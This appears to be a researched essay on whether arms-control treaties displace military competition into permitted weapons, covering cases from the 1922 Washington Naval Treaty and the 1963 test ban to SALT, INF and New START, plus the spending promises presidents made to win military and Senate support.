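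Melvin Laird and John Foster were chiefly responsible for the strategic cruise missile. Laird, the secretary of defense, believed that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and wanted to show that the United States would match its pace. He recommended starting a strategic cruise missile for submarines and speeding up work on Trident, the submarine missile that was also one of the military's conditions for supporting SALT. Foster, the Pentagon research director who had asked Congress for a hedge in case the agreements collapsed, feared that advanced Soviet anti-aircraft missiles might become able to shoot down ballistic warheads. He thought that a small, low-flying weapon would make retaliation more certain. Huisken finds neither man's argument well defined or convincing.

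Huisken finds clearer evidence that the American cruise missile was a bargaining chip. Early in SALT I, the Soviet Union refused to discuss cruise missiles, though its navy had many. American officials concluded that Moscow would have little reason to change its position unless the United States had comparable weapons. Huisken considers the strategic threat from the Soviet naval missiles marginal, but he allows that officials may have taken it seriously.

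The cruise missile became too valuable to trade away as a bargaining chip. It was 20 feet 3 inches long and 21 inches across, so it fitted a submarine's torpedo tube, and on radar it looked about as big as a seagull. It flew below 200 feet and corrected its course by measuring the height of the ground beneath it and comparing the readings with a digital map. This was expected to bring it within 100 to 300 feet of its target after a flight that could exceed 2,000 miles. Around the turn of 1975 it became clear that the missile deeply worried Moscow. But by then American officials and their NATO allies were finding more uses for it, and each one left the negotiators with less to offer. The SALT II text of 1979 only restricted the range of deployed sea- and ground-launched versions for two years.

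It is unclear how much of this SALT I caused. The timing and the bargaining motive suggest that it played a part, and the American strategic forces had no similar missile in development that would obviously have led to the same result. But the technology was already maturing. Designers reassessed cruise missiles in 1971 and 1972 and concluded that they could now build a far better one. By 1969–70 the United States also had plans for SCAD, an armed decoy that bombers would launch and that flew much like a cruise missile. The Navy had its own cruise-missile programme from 1971, according to *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, published by the maritime security centre CIMSEC. Its supporters struggled to sell the missile because it would have needed a new submarine. In 1973 they admitted that they had no urgent need for a long-range version to attack ships, and justified one as a cheap addition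 to the strategic missile.

CIMSEC describes the cruise missile as a technology that "begged for a home", and SALT I probably helped create a use for it. Without the talks, the Navy would quite likely have developed some long-range cruise missile later in the 1970s. The agreement made a strategic version immediately useful as a sign of resolve and a bargaining chip, before anyone had settled its wartime role. Cruise missiles are therefore a stronger case of displacement than MIRVs, although the evidence is more about why the programme started than about any transfer of money. The ABM Treaty cut Safeguard, the American missile-defence system, from a planned twelve sites to two at most, but only budget records could show whether any of the savings paid for cruise missiles.

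The later versions owe less to SALT I. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980) recounts that President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber on 30 June 1977 and proposed putting air-launched cruise missiles on existing bombers such as the B-52. The air-launched missile was largely a substitute for an expensive aircraft. In 1976 the Pentagon redirected the submarine version towards use in Europe, and in 1977 it began a ground-launched version for use there too, because NATO wanted to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger armies. By then, a small programme with a weak rationale had grown into a family of weapons with several strong rationales. Officials had mentioned 10,000 to 11,000 air-launched missiles as early as 1974–75.

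The cruise missile also affected weapons that no one had limited. American officials hoped that Moscow would have to spend heavily on air defence, leaving less for offensive missiles. A 1977 analysis quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear weapons, put the cost of modernising Soviet air defences at $10 billion to $15 billion. American officials gave a much higher estimate of at least $60 billion, or $6 billion to $7 billion a year over ten years, for up to 1,000 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, 50 to 100 radar aircraft and more than 1,000 fighters. Huisken thinks such estimates were too high because they included defences that Moscow was planning anyway, some of them against the B-1. The Soviet Union also copied the weapon. By February 1979 it had tested an air-launched cruise missile over about 750 miles, and Huisken infers that it had committed itself to new cruise missiles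 in 1975 or 1976.

### The SS-20

The Soviet Union produced its own weapon just outside the limits. SALT I counted a missile as an ICBM if it could fly further than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union, about 5,500 kilometres (3,400 miles). The SS-20, a scaled-down version of the intercontinental SS-16, had a range of a little over 3,000 miles, which was enough to reach all of Western Europe from Soviet territory but too short to count as an ICBM. It travelled on a wheeled launcher and carried three MIRVs.

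President Ford disclosed the missile to Congress in July 1976, and the first units became operational in 1977. By the end of 1979 the Soviet Union had about 140 launchers and was adding three to five a month.

The limit may have encouraged the SS-20, because its designers could reuse most of the SS-16, an intercontinental missile, without using up any of the Soviet allowance. The Interim Agreement didn't cover mobile launchers either, but a mobile ICBM would have defied the declared American position. A shorter-range missile avoided that dispute. Yet the Soviet Union had aimed missiles at Western Europe since 1959, long before SALT, and might well have replaced them without it. The SS-20 was to replace about 600 SS-4s and SS-5s, which were ageing and carried one warhead each. With three warheads each, 200 SS-20s could cover the same number of targets. The SS-20's derivation from the SS-16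 shows that the technology was available, but it is little evidence of why Moscow used it.

American negotiators originally meant to close this gap. According to the Office of the Historian, one of Smith's colleagues noted in June 1969 that every option under discussion would freeze intermediate-range missiles, but the 1972 agreement left them out. Many NATO officials then came to see the ground-launched cruise missile as the answer to the SS-20. SALT I had limited neither weapon, and each became a reason for having the other.

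### Would the Soviet build-up have happened anyway?

SALT's defenders point to the weapons it stopped. By the estimate in the 1972 briefing notes, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, carrying more than 1,000 missiles. The agreement limited it to 62 submarines and 950 launch tubes. The case in the notes is weaker for ICBMs, because Moscow might not have meant to build any more, though it now could not do so without breaking the agreement. SALT may therefore have prevented only a modest increase in launchers, which has to be weighed against the growth in warheads that it did nothing to prevent.

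The best argument that SALT did not push the Soviet Union into new weapons comes from many of SALT's own critics, who held that Moscow was building towards superiority whatever it signed. Laird said so in his annual report for 1972. Paul Nitze, who had served on the SALT delegation, believed that Moscow wanted agreements that would give it a lasting strategic advantage. Thomas Wolfe, another American analyst, expected it to keep rejecting any proposal to dismantle large parts of the forces it was still building. John McCloy, who advised Nixon on arms control, traced the build-up to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which, he said, Soviet leaders had vowed never to be in an inferior position again. If that was the cause, the new Soviet missiles would have appeared with or without SALT.

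The argument holds for the total Soviet effort but is much weaker for where that effort went. If Soviet leaders were as determined as the critics believed, they did not intend to save money, and the freeze may have shifted nearly every rouble it removed from silos and submarines into better missiles, a displacement ratio close to 1. If they mainly wanted equality with the United States, a MIRV ban in 1969 might have satisfied them, and much of the later competition was avoidable. We can't tell which from the American records, because they show what Washington believed about Soviet intentions, not what the Politburo had decided.

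## Which other treaties displaced competition, and which did not?

SALT covered one family of weapons and bound two states, so its effects may have been unusual. Other treaties have limited warships, nuclear tests, missile defences, lasers and germ weapons. States responded to some of these treaties by shifting effort into whatever was still legal, but shifted very little after others. The Soviet Union secretly went on making germ weapons after renouncing them.

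### Battleships and cruisers

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy stopped building battleships and battle cruisers for ten years and accepted fixed ratios between their fleets. According to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), the treaty did not limit the number of smaller ships because France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it relied on to fight submarines. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, settled for limiting each cruiser to 10,000 tons and guns no larger than eight inches, so a navy could still have as many cruisers as it liked.

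The navies soon began planning cruisers of exactly that size. Japan started four in 1923. That year the British naval staff recommended 17, and the General Board, which advised the US Navy on ships, then asked for 16. The reference article *Treaty Cruiser* points out that the maximum size also served as a minimum, presumably because no admiral wanted a cruiser weaker than those his rivals could build. The General Board wanted eight-inch guns, a speed of 35 knots and a range of 10,000 miles in a 10,000-ton ship, which left little weight for armour.

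Displacement does not fully explain the cruiser building that followed the treaty, because the US Navy had already wanted such ships. In 1920 an admiral presented the General Board with a plan for ten cruisers of 10,000 tons, after American officers had admired Britain's wartime Hawkins class (9,750 tons, with 7.5-inch guns). Some American blueprints of that year were for 12,000 tons, so the treaty may have made a few cruisers smaller. Japan's 1920 building plan already included twelve cruisers. Governments also had reasons unrelated to the treaty. In 1923 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, hoped that building cruisers would create jobs in struggling naval yards. In 1924 the US Congress authorised eight cruisers but at first voted no money for them.

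The treaty did make cruisers more valuable. With battleships frozen, a cruiser was the most powerful gun-armed ship a navy could add. Japanese planners intended to use cruisers, submarines, carriers and torpedo-armed destroyers to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, before fighting a decisive battle. These ships would do part of the work that extra battleships might have done. The treaty also stopped the United States from fortifying its islands in the western Pacific, which strengthened the American navy's argument for long-range ships. Some of the displacement was physical, since the Americans turned two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers, although the treaty limited carriers too.

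Closing the cruiser gap took eight years. Britain went to a conference at Geneva in 1927 with a plan to divide cruisers into heavy and light, according to the historian Szudarek, but the conference failed. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, the United States and Britain could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers and Japan 105,500 tons, with no destroyer above 1,850 tons. France and Italy did not accept these limits.

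Designers then adapted to the new rules. The London treaty was strictest about cruisers with eight-inch guns, so Japan gave each Mogami-class cruiser fifteen 6.1-inch guns and later replaced them with eight-inch guns. The United States responded with the Brooklyn class, which carried fifteen six-inch guns.

### Nuclear tests after 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could still test underground, and their testing clearly moved there, although published counts differ by a test or two.

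| Year | US tests | US tests underground | Soviet tests | Soviet tests underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 10 | 59 | 1 |
| 1962 | 96 | 57 | 79 | 1 |
| 1963 | 47 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 45 | 9 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 38 | 14 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 48 | 18 | 18 |

Going by the American figures, the treaty displaced less testing than its reputation suggests. The United States had moved most of its testing underground by 1962, and carried out fewer underground tests in each of the next four years than in 1962. It might have cut back further without the treaty, since President Kennedy had promised the military a vigorous underground programme in return for supporting the treaty.

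The Soviet Union, by contrast, had tested almost entirely in the atmosphere. From 1964 to 1966 it averaged about 14 underground tests a year. How much of its testing moved depends on what the treaty is supposed to have prevented. If the Soviet Union would otherwise have kept up its 1962 pace of 78 atmospheric tests a year, then fewer than a fifth of them moved underground. But 1962 was exceptional, because both sides were catching up after a pause in testing from late 1958 to 1961. Between 1955 and 1958 the Soviet Union averaged about 16 tests a year, and against that baseline more than four-fifths of them moved. (These are ratios of tests, not of spending.)

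France and China stayed outside the Partial Test Ban Treaty and tested in the atmosphere, France over the Pacific from 1966 to 1974 and China until 1980. This is good evidence that the treaty, rather than a general change in technology, kept the Soviet Union's tests underground.

The displacement also did less harm here than in the naval case. Weapon designers continued their work through underground tests, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race, but these tests released far less of the fallout that had alarmed the public. A treaty can therefore displace an activity and still achieve one of its main purposes. A 1974 treaty later limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all tests, but it has never entered into force.

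### The INF Treaty and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but only those based on land, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes. Similar missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, including the Soviet SS-20s and the American ground-launched cruise missiles.

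The treaty still allowed these missiles, so if it had strongly displaced competition, their numbers should have grown in the following years. The United States already had production lines, having put air-launched cruise missiles on its bombers in 1982 and begun arming ships with Tomahawk cruise missiles soon afterwards. NATO also planned a new nuclear missile for aircraft in Europe. But the Cold War was ending, and neither government had much reason to build more. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush cancelled the aircraft missile and withdrew nuclear Tomahawks from the fleet, and Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar cuts to Soviet naval weapons.

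Russia did later invest heavily in missiles of this range for ships and aircraft. In October 2015, its ships in the Caspian Sea fired Kalibr cruise missiles at targets in Syria about 1,500 kilometres away. The ban on land-based missiles may have made Kalibr more attractive. But the navy also wanted a missile that could strike land from small ships, and the United States had shown in several wars how useful such weapons were. Kalibr matured nearly thirty years after the treaty and has too many possible causes to count as clear displacement.

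The United States said that Russia also broke the treaty by developing a land-based cruise missile called the 9M729. Russia denied this. The treaty let either side test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In 2018 the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had used this rule to hide its work on a banned missile, testing it at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

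New START, signed in April 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It raised the question of whether those limits covered boost-glide weapons, which a rocket launches to great speed before they glide through the upper atmosphere to the target. The Pentagon wanted a non-nuclear weapon that could hit any place on Earth within an hour. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the American position in a letter reported by the Washington Times. Any warhead on an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile would count towards the limits, even a non-nuclear one, but boost-glide weapons would not, because the treaty did not define them. Russia had wanted to ban non-nuclear warheads on long-range missiles altogether.

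The treaty left boost-glide weapons unrestricted, which gave the Pentagon a reason to prefer them, but probably a weak one. Mullen wrote that the limits left room for any non-nuclear ballistic missiles the United States might want to deploy. Congress had already refused to pay for putting non-nuclear warheads on Trident submarine missiles, partly because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. The glider programme also predated the treaty, and its first test flight came two weeks after the signing.

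Russia's nuclear glider, Avangard, entered service in 2019. It is launched on an old intercontinental missile, and Russia accepted that those missiles counted under New START, so the treaty limited this boost-glide weapon. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor that could settle whether other gliders would count.

### Missile defences and blinding lasers

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut each side's allowance from two sites to one. The United States closed its only site in 1976, a few months after completing it, while the Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. For nearly three decades, neither country built a nationwide missile defence or found another weapon that could do the same job.

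Money that would have gone into interceptors may have gone to other weapons, such as missiles accurate enough to destroy enemy missiles in their silos, but nobody has traced such a shift convincingly. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that theorists of the 1950s and 1960s grouped large, accurate missiles with missile defences, because a country could use either to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. On that view, better missile guidance was partly a substitute for defence. However, the superpowers were already improving their guidance before 1972, and they wanted accuracy for other reasons too.

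American spending on short-range missile defence, which the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed, grew in the 1990s. Iraq's Scud missile attacks on Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991 explain that growth better than the treaty does. President Reagan's Star Wars research programme, announced in 1983, wasn't displaced competition either, because it was for defence against long-range missiles, which the treaty restricted.

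The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002 and began placing interceptors in Alaska in 2004, so the limit had been preventing a deployment that at least one government wanted. Vladimir Putin later presented Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, as a response to the withdrawal. He had political reasons to blame Washington, and Soviet engineers had already worked on gliders in the 1980s. But if his account is partly true, removing a limit can also lead a rival to develop new weapons.

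Blinding lasers are a simpler case. A 1995 protocol to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had recently been offering a portable laser of this kind for sale, and the Pentagon cancelled one in October 1995, shortly before governments adopted the protocol. The protocol still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, damage enemy sensors and dazzle people temporarily.

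They were already using lasers for most of these purposes, and there is little sign that the ban accelerated any of these uses. The United States sent dazzlers to Iraq from 2006 because it needed a way to warn drivers approaching checkpoints. The protocol succeeded partly because states gave up so little by joining it. No major power's war plans depended on blinding soldiers, and armies could already disable them with rifles and artillery. The ban also came before any country had a large programme whose staff and contractors would need new work. A ban on general AI would come much later in the technology's development and would remove something governments value far more.

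### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

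This was evasion rather than displacement, because the Soviet Union was working on weapons it had given up. The convention lacked inspectors. Widening it would have achieved nothing, because it already covered every biological weapon. A treaty can suffer from evasion and displacement at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* mentions that Japan cheated on its naval commitments between the wars, and Japan also built the ships that the treaties allowed.

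The scale of the Soviet effort was unusual. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, reviews every state biological programme from 1946 to 2010 and finds that only the American and Soviet ones aimed to kill on the scale of nuclear weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had a large nuclear arsenal, so it could give up germ weapons without a replacement. But the Soviet Union had a comparable arsenal and kept its biological programme.

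### Do states treat these weapons as substitutes?

Officials have often called chemical and biological weapons the poor man's atomic bomb. The phrase implies that a country that cannot get nuclear weapons will turn to chemical or biological ones instead. If countries do this, it would support the displacement thesis. In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, Horowitz and Narang (2014) tested the idea statistically.

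They collected data on which countries sought or possessed chemical and biological weapons in each year from 1945 to 2000, and combined it with existing data on nuclear programmes. By their count, 33 states pursued chemical weapons and 16 pursued biological ones. They then used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a country is to start a programme in a given year if it has not already done so. Some versions of the model also accounted for wealth, nuclear-armed allies, land borders, domestic unrest and membership of the relevant treaty.

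The results are hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that one group is twice as likely as another to start a programme in a given year. Countries seeking nuclear weapons had a ratio of 8 for starting to seek chemical weapons, or about 5 with the other factors included. For countries that already had nuclear weapons, the ratio was almost zero. In *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, their introduction to the journal issue containing the study, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) describe the weapons as complements at the pursuit stage and substitutes at the possession stage, meaning that countries seek several kinds together, then lose interest in the others once they have nuclear weapons.

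Poor Toulabi rejects the second half of that conclusion. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every country that acquired nuclear weapons already had chemical ones. The model includes only countries that could still start a chemical programme, so every nuclear state had already left the sample. The ratio is near zero because no nuclear state remained that could start one. Many of these states kept their chemical weapons for years after they acquired nuclear weapons.

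He also questions the data. For example, the study lists Afghanistan as seeking chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, but according to one of its two sources, the main allegation was that the government let Soviet forces keep and use them there. The data file behind the published statistics also leaves out some programmes that appear in the article's tables.

When Poor Toulabi reran the models with his own data, the near-zero ratios disappeared. Having nuclear weapons no longer had a statistically significant effect on whether a country began seeking chemical or biological weapons. Seeking nuclear weapons had no significant effect on chemical programmes either. In the simpler model, countries seeking nuclear weapons were more likely to start a biological programme (a ratio of 2.6), but this result was no longer significant once he added the other factors.

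His criticism of the original study is convincing, but it does not prove that substitution never happens. In Horowitz and Narang's data, only five countries sought nuclear and biological weapons at the same time, in 60 country-years out of more than 7,000. With so few cases, even a fairly large effect could fail to reach statistical significance.

Neither analysis directly tests whether countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became more likely to seek chemical or biological weapons, because both include membership of that treaty only when predicting nuclear programmes. The models also record only whether a programme began, so they would miss a country that moved money into an existing one. Poor Toulabi found that members of the Biological Weapons Convention were about a fifth as likely as other countries to start seeking biological weapons. But countries with no interest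 in such weapons are more willing to join, and the Soviet Union, a member, would not count as starting because its programme was already under way.

### What do the displacing cases share?

| Treaty | Class limited | Where effort went | Did that work predate the treaty? | Did a later treaty close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Battleships, battle cruisers and carriers | Cruisers of 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns | Yes, at least as plans | Yes, in 1930, for three of the five powers |
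| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests, mainly on the Soviet side | Yes in the United States; barely in the Soviet Union | Partly; the full ban of 1996 is not in force |
| INF, 1987 | Land-based missiles, 500–5,500 km | Little at first; much later, Russian missiles on ships and aircraft | Yes | No |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear forces | Boost-glide weapons, probably for other reasons | Yes | No |
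| ABM, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | No clear replacement | Not applicable | Not applicable; the United States left in 2002 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Little change in other military lasers | Yes, for most uses | No |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | All biological weapons | Secret Soviet work on the same weapons (evasion) | Yes | No |

The clearest displacement followed the Washington treaty and the test ban, when the parties still regarded one another as likely enemies. Within a few years of the INF Treaty, its parties no longer did, and even the missiles that remained unrestricted became less important.

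For competition to shift to a permitted alternative, the alternative also has to do much the same job as what was banned. Warhead designers can learn most of what they need from underground explosions, so Soviet testing could resume within months. A cruiser could do only some of a battleship's work, so the naval treaty changed strategy and ship design more clearly than it increased the total number of ships. No permitted system could replace a nationwide missile defence.

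Almost all of the displaced effort went into work already under way. Navies had drawings for large cruisers, and the United States had a working underground test site in Nevada. That head start made it easier to shift quickly, though some of the growth would probably have happened without a treaty.

These cases cannot show how often treaties displace competition. Historians write about the cruisers of the 1920s because something dramatic followed the treaty, and they pay less attention to quieter agreements. Thomson's guide also covers treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, space and the seabed. The superpowers had few plans to put weapons in most of these places, so there was little effort to displace. Including such treaties would make displacement look rarer, while counting only treaties on weapons that states badly wanted would make it look more common. To estimate a base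 rate, a researcher would need to list all arms agreements of a given kind and choose which permitted weapons to examine before finding out what happened to them.

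## What did governments promise their militaries to win support for treaties?

An American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting approve it, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. Senators listen to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so the Chiefs can set conditions for supporting a treaty. Several presidents have met those conditions by promising the military something in return.

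Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a Congressional Research Service report, observes that debate often leaves votes unchanged, but bargaining often changes them. An undecided senator may want spending that offsets the treaty's risks. Another may think the treaty does little harm and want something in return for a yes vote. But a president must limit these offers, because a package that is too generous to the weapons programme may lose the votes of the treaty's own supporters.

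### The 1963 test ban

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out their terms for the Limited Test Ban Treaty in *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They wanted to be sure that the treaty would not lock in an important Soviet lead, that successful cheating would not seriously upset the military balance, and that the United States could withdraw easily. If the treaty did not meet either of the first two conditions, it had to bring advantages elsewhere.

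The Chiefs themselves said the treaty fell short, because the Soviet Union was probably ahead in very powerful weapons and the United States could not catch up without testing in the atmosphere. They accepted this because they saw political gains, including a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing. But they asked for four "safeguards": an aggressive programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection of foreign tests.

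They worried most that "euphoria" in the West would make the United States and its allies less willing to spend on defence. The safeguards were partly meant to keep Congress from treating the treaty as a reason to cut the nuclear programme.

In September, Kennedy gave the Senate "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" covering all four in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test* (1963). He promised the money for underground tests without naming a sum. The letter helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than needed.

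The government kept its promise on underground tests for almost thirty years. In 1971 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, told senators that without the tests conducted since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles would have been at best a fraction as effective against defended targets. Those missiles carried America's MIRVs, so the tests that the treaty permitted helped improve weapons that SALT I later left unrestricted.

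Readiness to test in the atmosphere did not last as long. It was expensive, and underground tests had made it less useful. President Ford reduced it to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred further spending on it in 1993. The Senate endorsed the underground test programme again in 1990, in updated safeguards attached to the treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but Congress suspended all testing in 1992.

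### SALT I, Trident and the B-1

In 1971 Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Secretary of Defense Laird that "an active program of hedges" should accompany any SALT agreement. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (Moorer 1971) did not yet specify particular weapons. That November the Chiefs objected to any freeze on offensive missiles because it would leave the Soviet Union with 600 more than the United States.

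By spring 1972, the Joint Chiefs were willing to accept a freeze in return for new weapons. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1969–1972* (Poole, 2013) traces the bargaining using official files and Moorer's unusually candid diary. On 1 May, Moorer told Nixon that the Chiefs could support Brezhnev's latest terms only if the United States immediately accelerated Trident, its next missile submarine. On 19 May, Moorer told sceptical members of Congress that "we could not live with this proposed agreement" unless they funded Trident and the B-1 bomber.

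The deal nearly collapsed on 25 May, while Nixon was in Moscow, when the Soviet side insisted on keeping some old submarines outside the limits. The Chiefs said they would "acquiesce", provided that the United States accelerated its offensive programmes. Haig, Kissinger's deputy, asked for a more supportive word. The Chiefs considered "concur", "endorse", "consent" and "accept" before settling on "in accord", and they kept the condition about weapons. The White House also had leverage over the Chiefs. In March, Kissinger had told Laird that perhaps the administration shouldn't reappoint Moorer if he couldn't get the Chiefs' support.

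A week after the signing, the Chiefs sent Laird a longer list of conditions. They wanted assurances of better intelligence on Soviet compliance, aggressive modernisation and vigorous research. They also wanted the government to maintain momentum on Trident and the B-1, build a missile defence around Washington, produce enough nuclear material for new warheads, and speed up early work on the submarine-launched cruise missile. Laird attached similar conditions, including the cruise missile. Van Cleave (1972), in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, told senators that both Laird and the Chiefs considered the agreements acceptable only if Congress paid for the B-1, Trident and a strong research programme.

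Van Cleave had advised the American delegation but opposed the result. He pointed out that the administration was presenting SALT as a check on the arms race while saying it was tolerable only if the United States built more weapons. The Senate nevertheless approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. The Interim Agreement on missile launchers did not legally need the Senate's consent, but Nixon asked Congress to endorse it, and the Senate did so by the same margin.

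The Chiefs got much of what they asked for, but slowly. The first Trident submarine became operational in 1981. The B-1, which Carter cancelled and Reagan revived, entered service in 1986, fourteen years after Moorer demanded it. Congress never funded the missile defence around Washington.

### SALT II and the MX

Carter approved full-scale development of the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads, in June 1979, days before he signed SALT II. The air force had been working on the missile since the early 1970s. Carter made the decision partly to reassure the Joint Chiefs and senators who feared that American silos would not survive an attack. The plan was to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, which officials estimated would cost about $33 billion.

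The Senate never voted on SALT II, because Carter asked it to suspend consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan continued the MX program but dropped the shelters. The first missiles went into ordinary silos in 1986, and the United States deployed only 50. The government therefore kept only part of Carter's promise, and the promise did not lead to a ratified treaty.

### The laboratories in the 1990s

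After Congress stopped nuclear tests, the weapons laboratories needed another way to make sure ageing warheads still worked. In 1993 Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which relies on computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. When Clinton (1995) decided to seek a ban on all nuclear tests, he called for "sustained bipartisan support" for the programme over at least a decade. He had ordered the programme almost two years earlier, with the support of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

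Clinton attached six safeguards to the test ban, including commitments to stockpile stewardship, the laboratories and readiness to resume testing. In remarks printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1995), he said he had been able to choose a complete ban because the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him that they could maintain the arsenal without tests. The directors therefore had influence usually associated with the Joint Chiefs, since Clinton would have found a complete ban much harder to defend without their assurance.

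Four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty together with its safeguards, in a statement reproduced in International Information Programs' *Statements Supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Senate voted to make the safeguards binding on the president, then rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The laboratories still kept the programme that had been offered as compensation for the treaty.

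### New START and the plan of 2010

New START came with a ten-year spending plan. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators in June 2010 that the Pentagon planned to invest $100 billion in missiles, submarines and bombers. The Energy Department would put $80 billion into warheads and the factories and laboratories that maintain them. Chilton called these investments "essential" (Daniel, 2010, *Arms Reduction Treaty Would Make U.S. Safer, Officials Say*). Republican senators led by Jon Kyl wanted more, and in November the White House added about $4 billion over five years to the warhead plan. The Senate approved the treaty in December by 71 votes to 26.

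Congress then provided most of the money the administration requested for warheads. The Congressional Research Service (2011) and its updates of 2012, 2013 and 2014 give the sums for Weapons Activities, the budget category that includes stockpile stewardship.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Provided ($ billion) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.630 | 7.214 | 5% |
| 2013 | 7.577 | 6.971 | 8% |
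| 2014 | 7.868 | 7.781 | 1% |

The 2013 shortfall includes automatic government-wide cuts that Congress had imposed to reduce the deficit. Over the three years, Congress provided about 95 percent of the requests. By 2016 the annual sum had reached $8.846 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, up from $6.896 billion in 2011.

Most of the $180 billion was not new money for New START, because the United States would have had to maintain its missiles and warheads anyway. Repeating the 2011 warhead budget every year for a decade would have cost $69 billion of the planned $80 billion, and inflation of 2 percent a year would account for more than half of the remaining $11 billion. The 2011 budget may itself have included an early increase meant to win votes, so this calculation could understate the treaty's effect. The $4 billion that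 the White House added in November is better evidence of new money, because the administration was still looking for votes at the time.

### How much did the treaties cause?

A government can promise to add money, bring forward a programme or protect an existing one. The table separates what existed before each bargain from what the bargain seems to have added.

| Promise | Before the bargain | Added by the bargain |
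|---|---|---|
| Underground tests, 1963 | Under way since 1961 | A commitment to continue |
| Readiness for atmospheric tests, 1963 | Not needed while such tests were legal | A new standing cost |
| Trident, 1972 | In development | A promise to accelerate |
| B-1, 1972 | In development | A commitment to continue |
| Submarine cruise missile, 1972 | Little more than a concept | Earlier and faster development |
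| MX, 1979 | In development | Probably the timing of its approval |
| Stockpile stewardship, 1995 | Ordered in 1993 | A commitment for a decade or more |
| Warhead plan, 2010 | Largely planned already | About $4 billion over five years |

The promise of underground tests can look larger than it was, because the tests were already under way. The Arms Control Association recounts that Kennedy authorised them in September 1961, after the Soviet Union had broken a pause in testing. His 1963 letter acknowledged that such testing "is now going on". The treaty may still have protected the programme from later cuts.

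Poole's account also gives reason to doubt that SALT I caused Trident. In November 1971 Nixon remarked that missile submarines were one area in which Congress would support an increase. The following March he said a deal on submarines was in the American interest, but that without one, "we can get a program". He evidently expected Congress to fund new submarines either way. As for the promised acceleration, officials had estimated in November that even an accelerated programme could not produce a working Trident before 1977, and it actually took until 1981. SALT I may have made Trident arrive sooner, but not by enough to make up for its delays.

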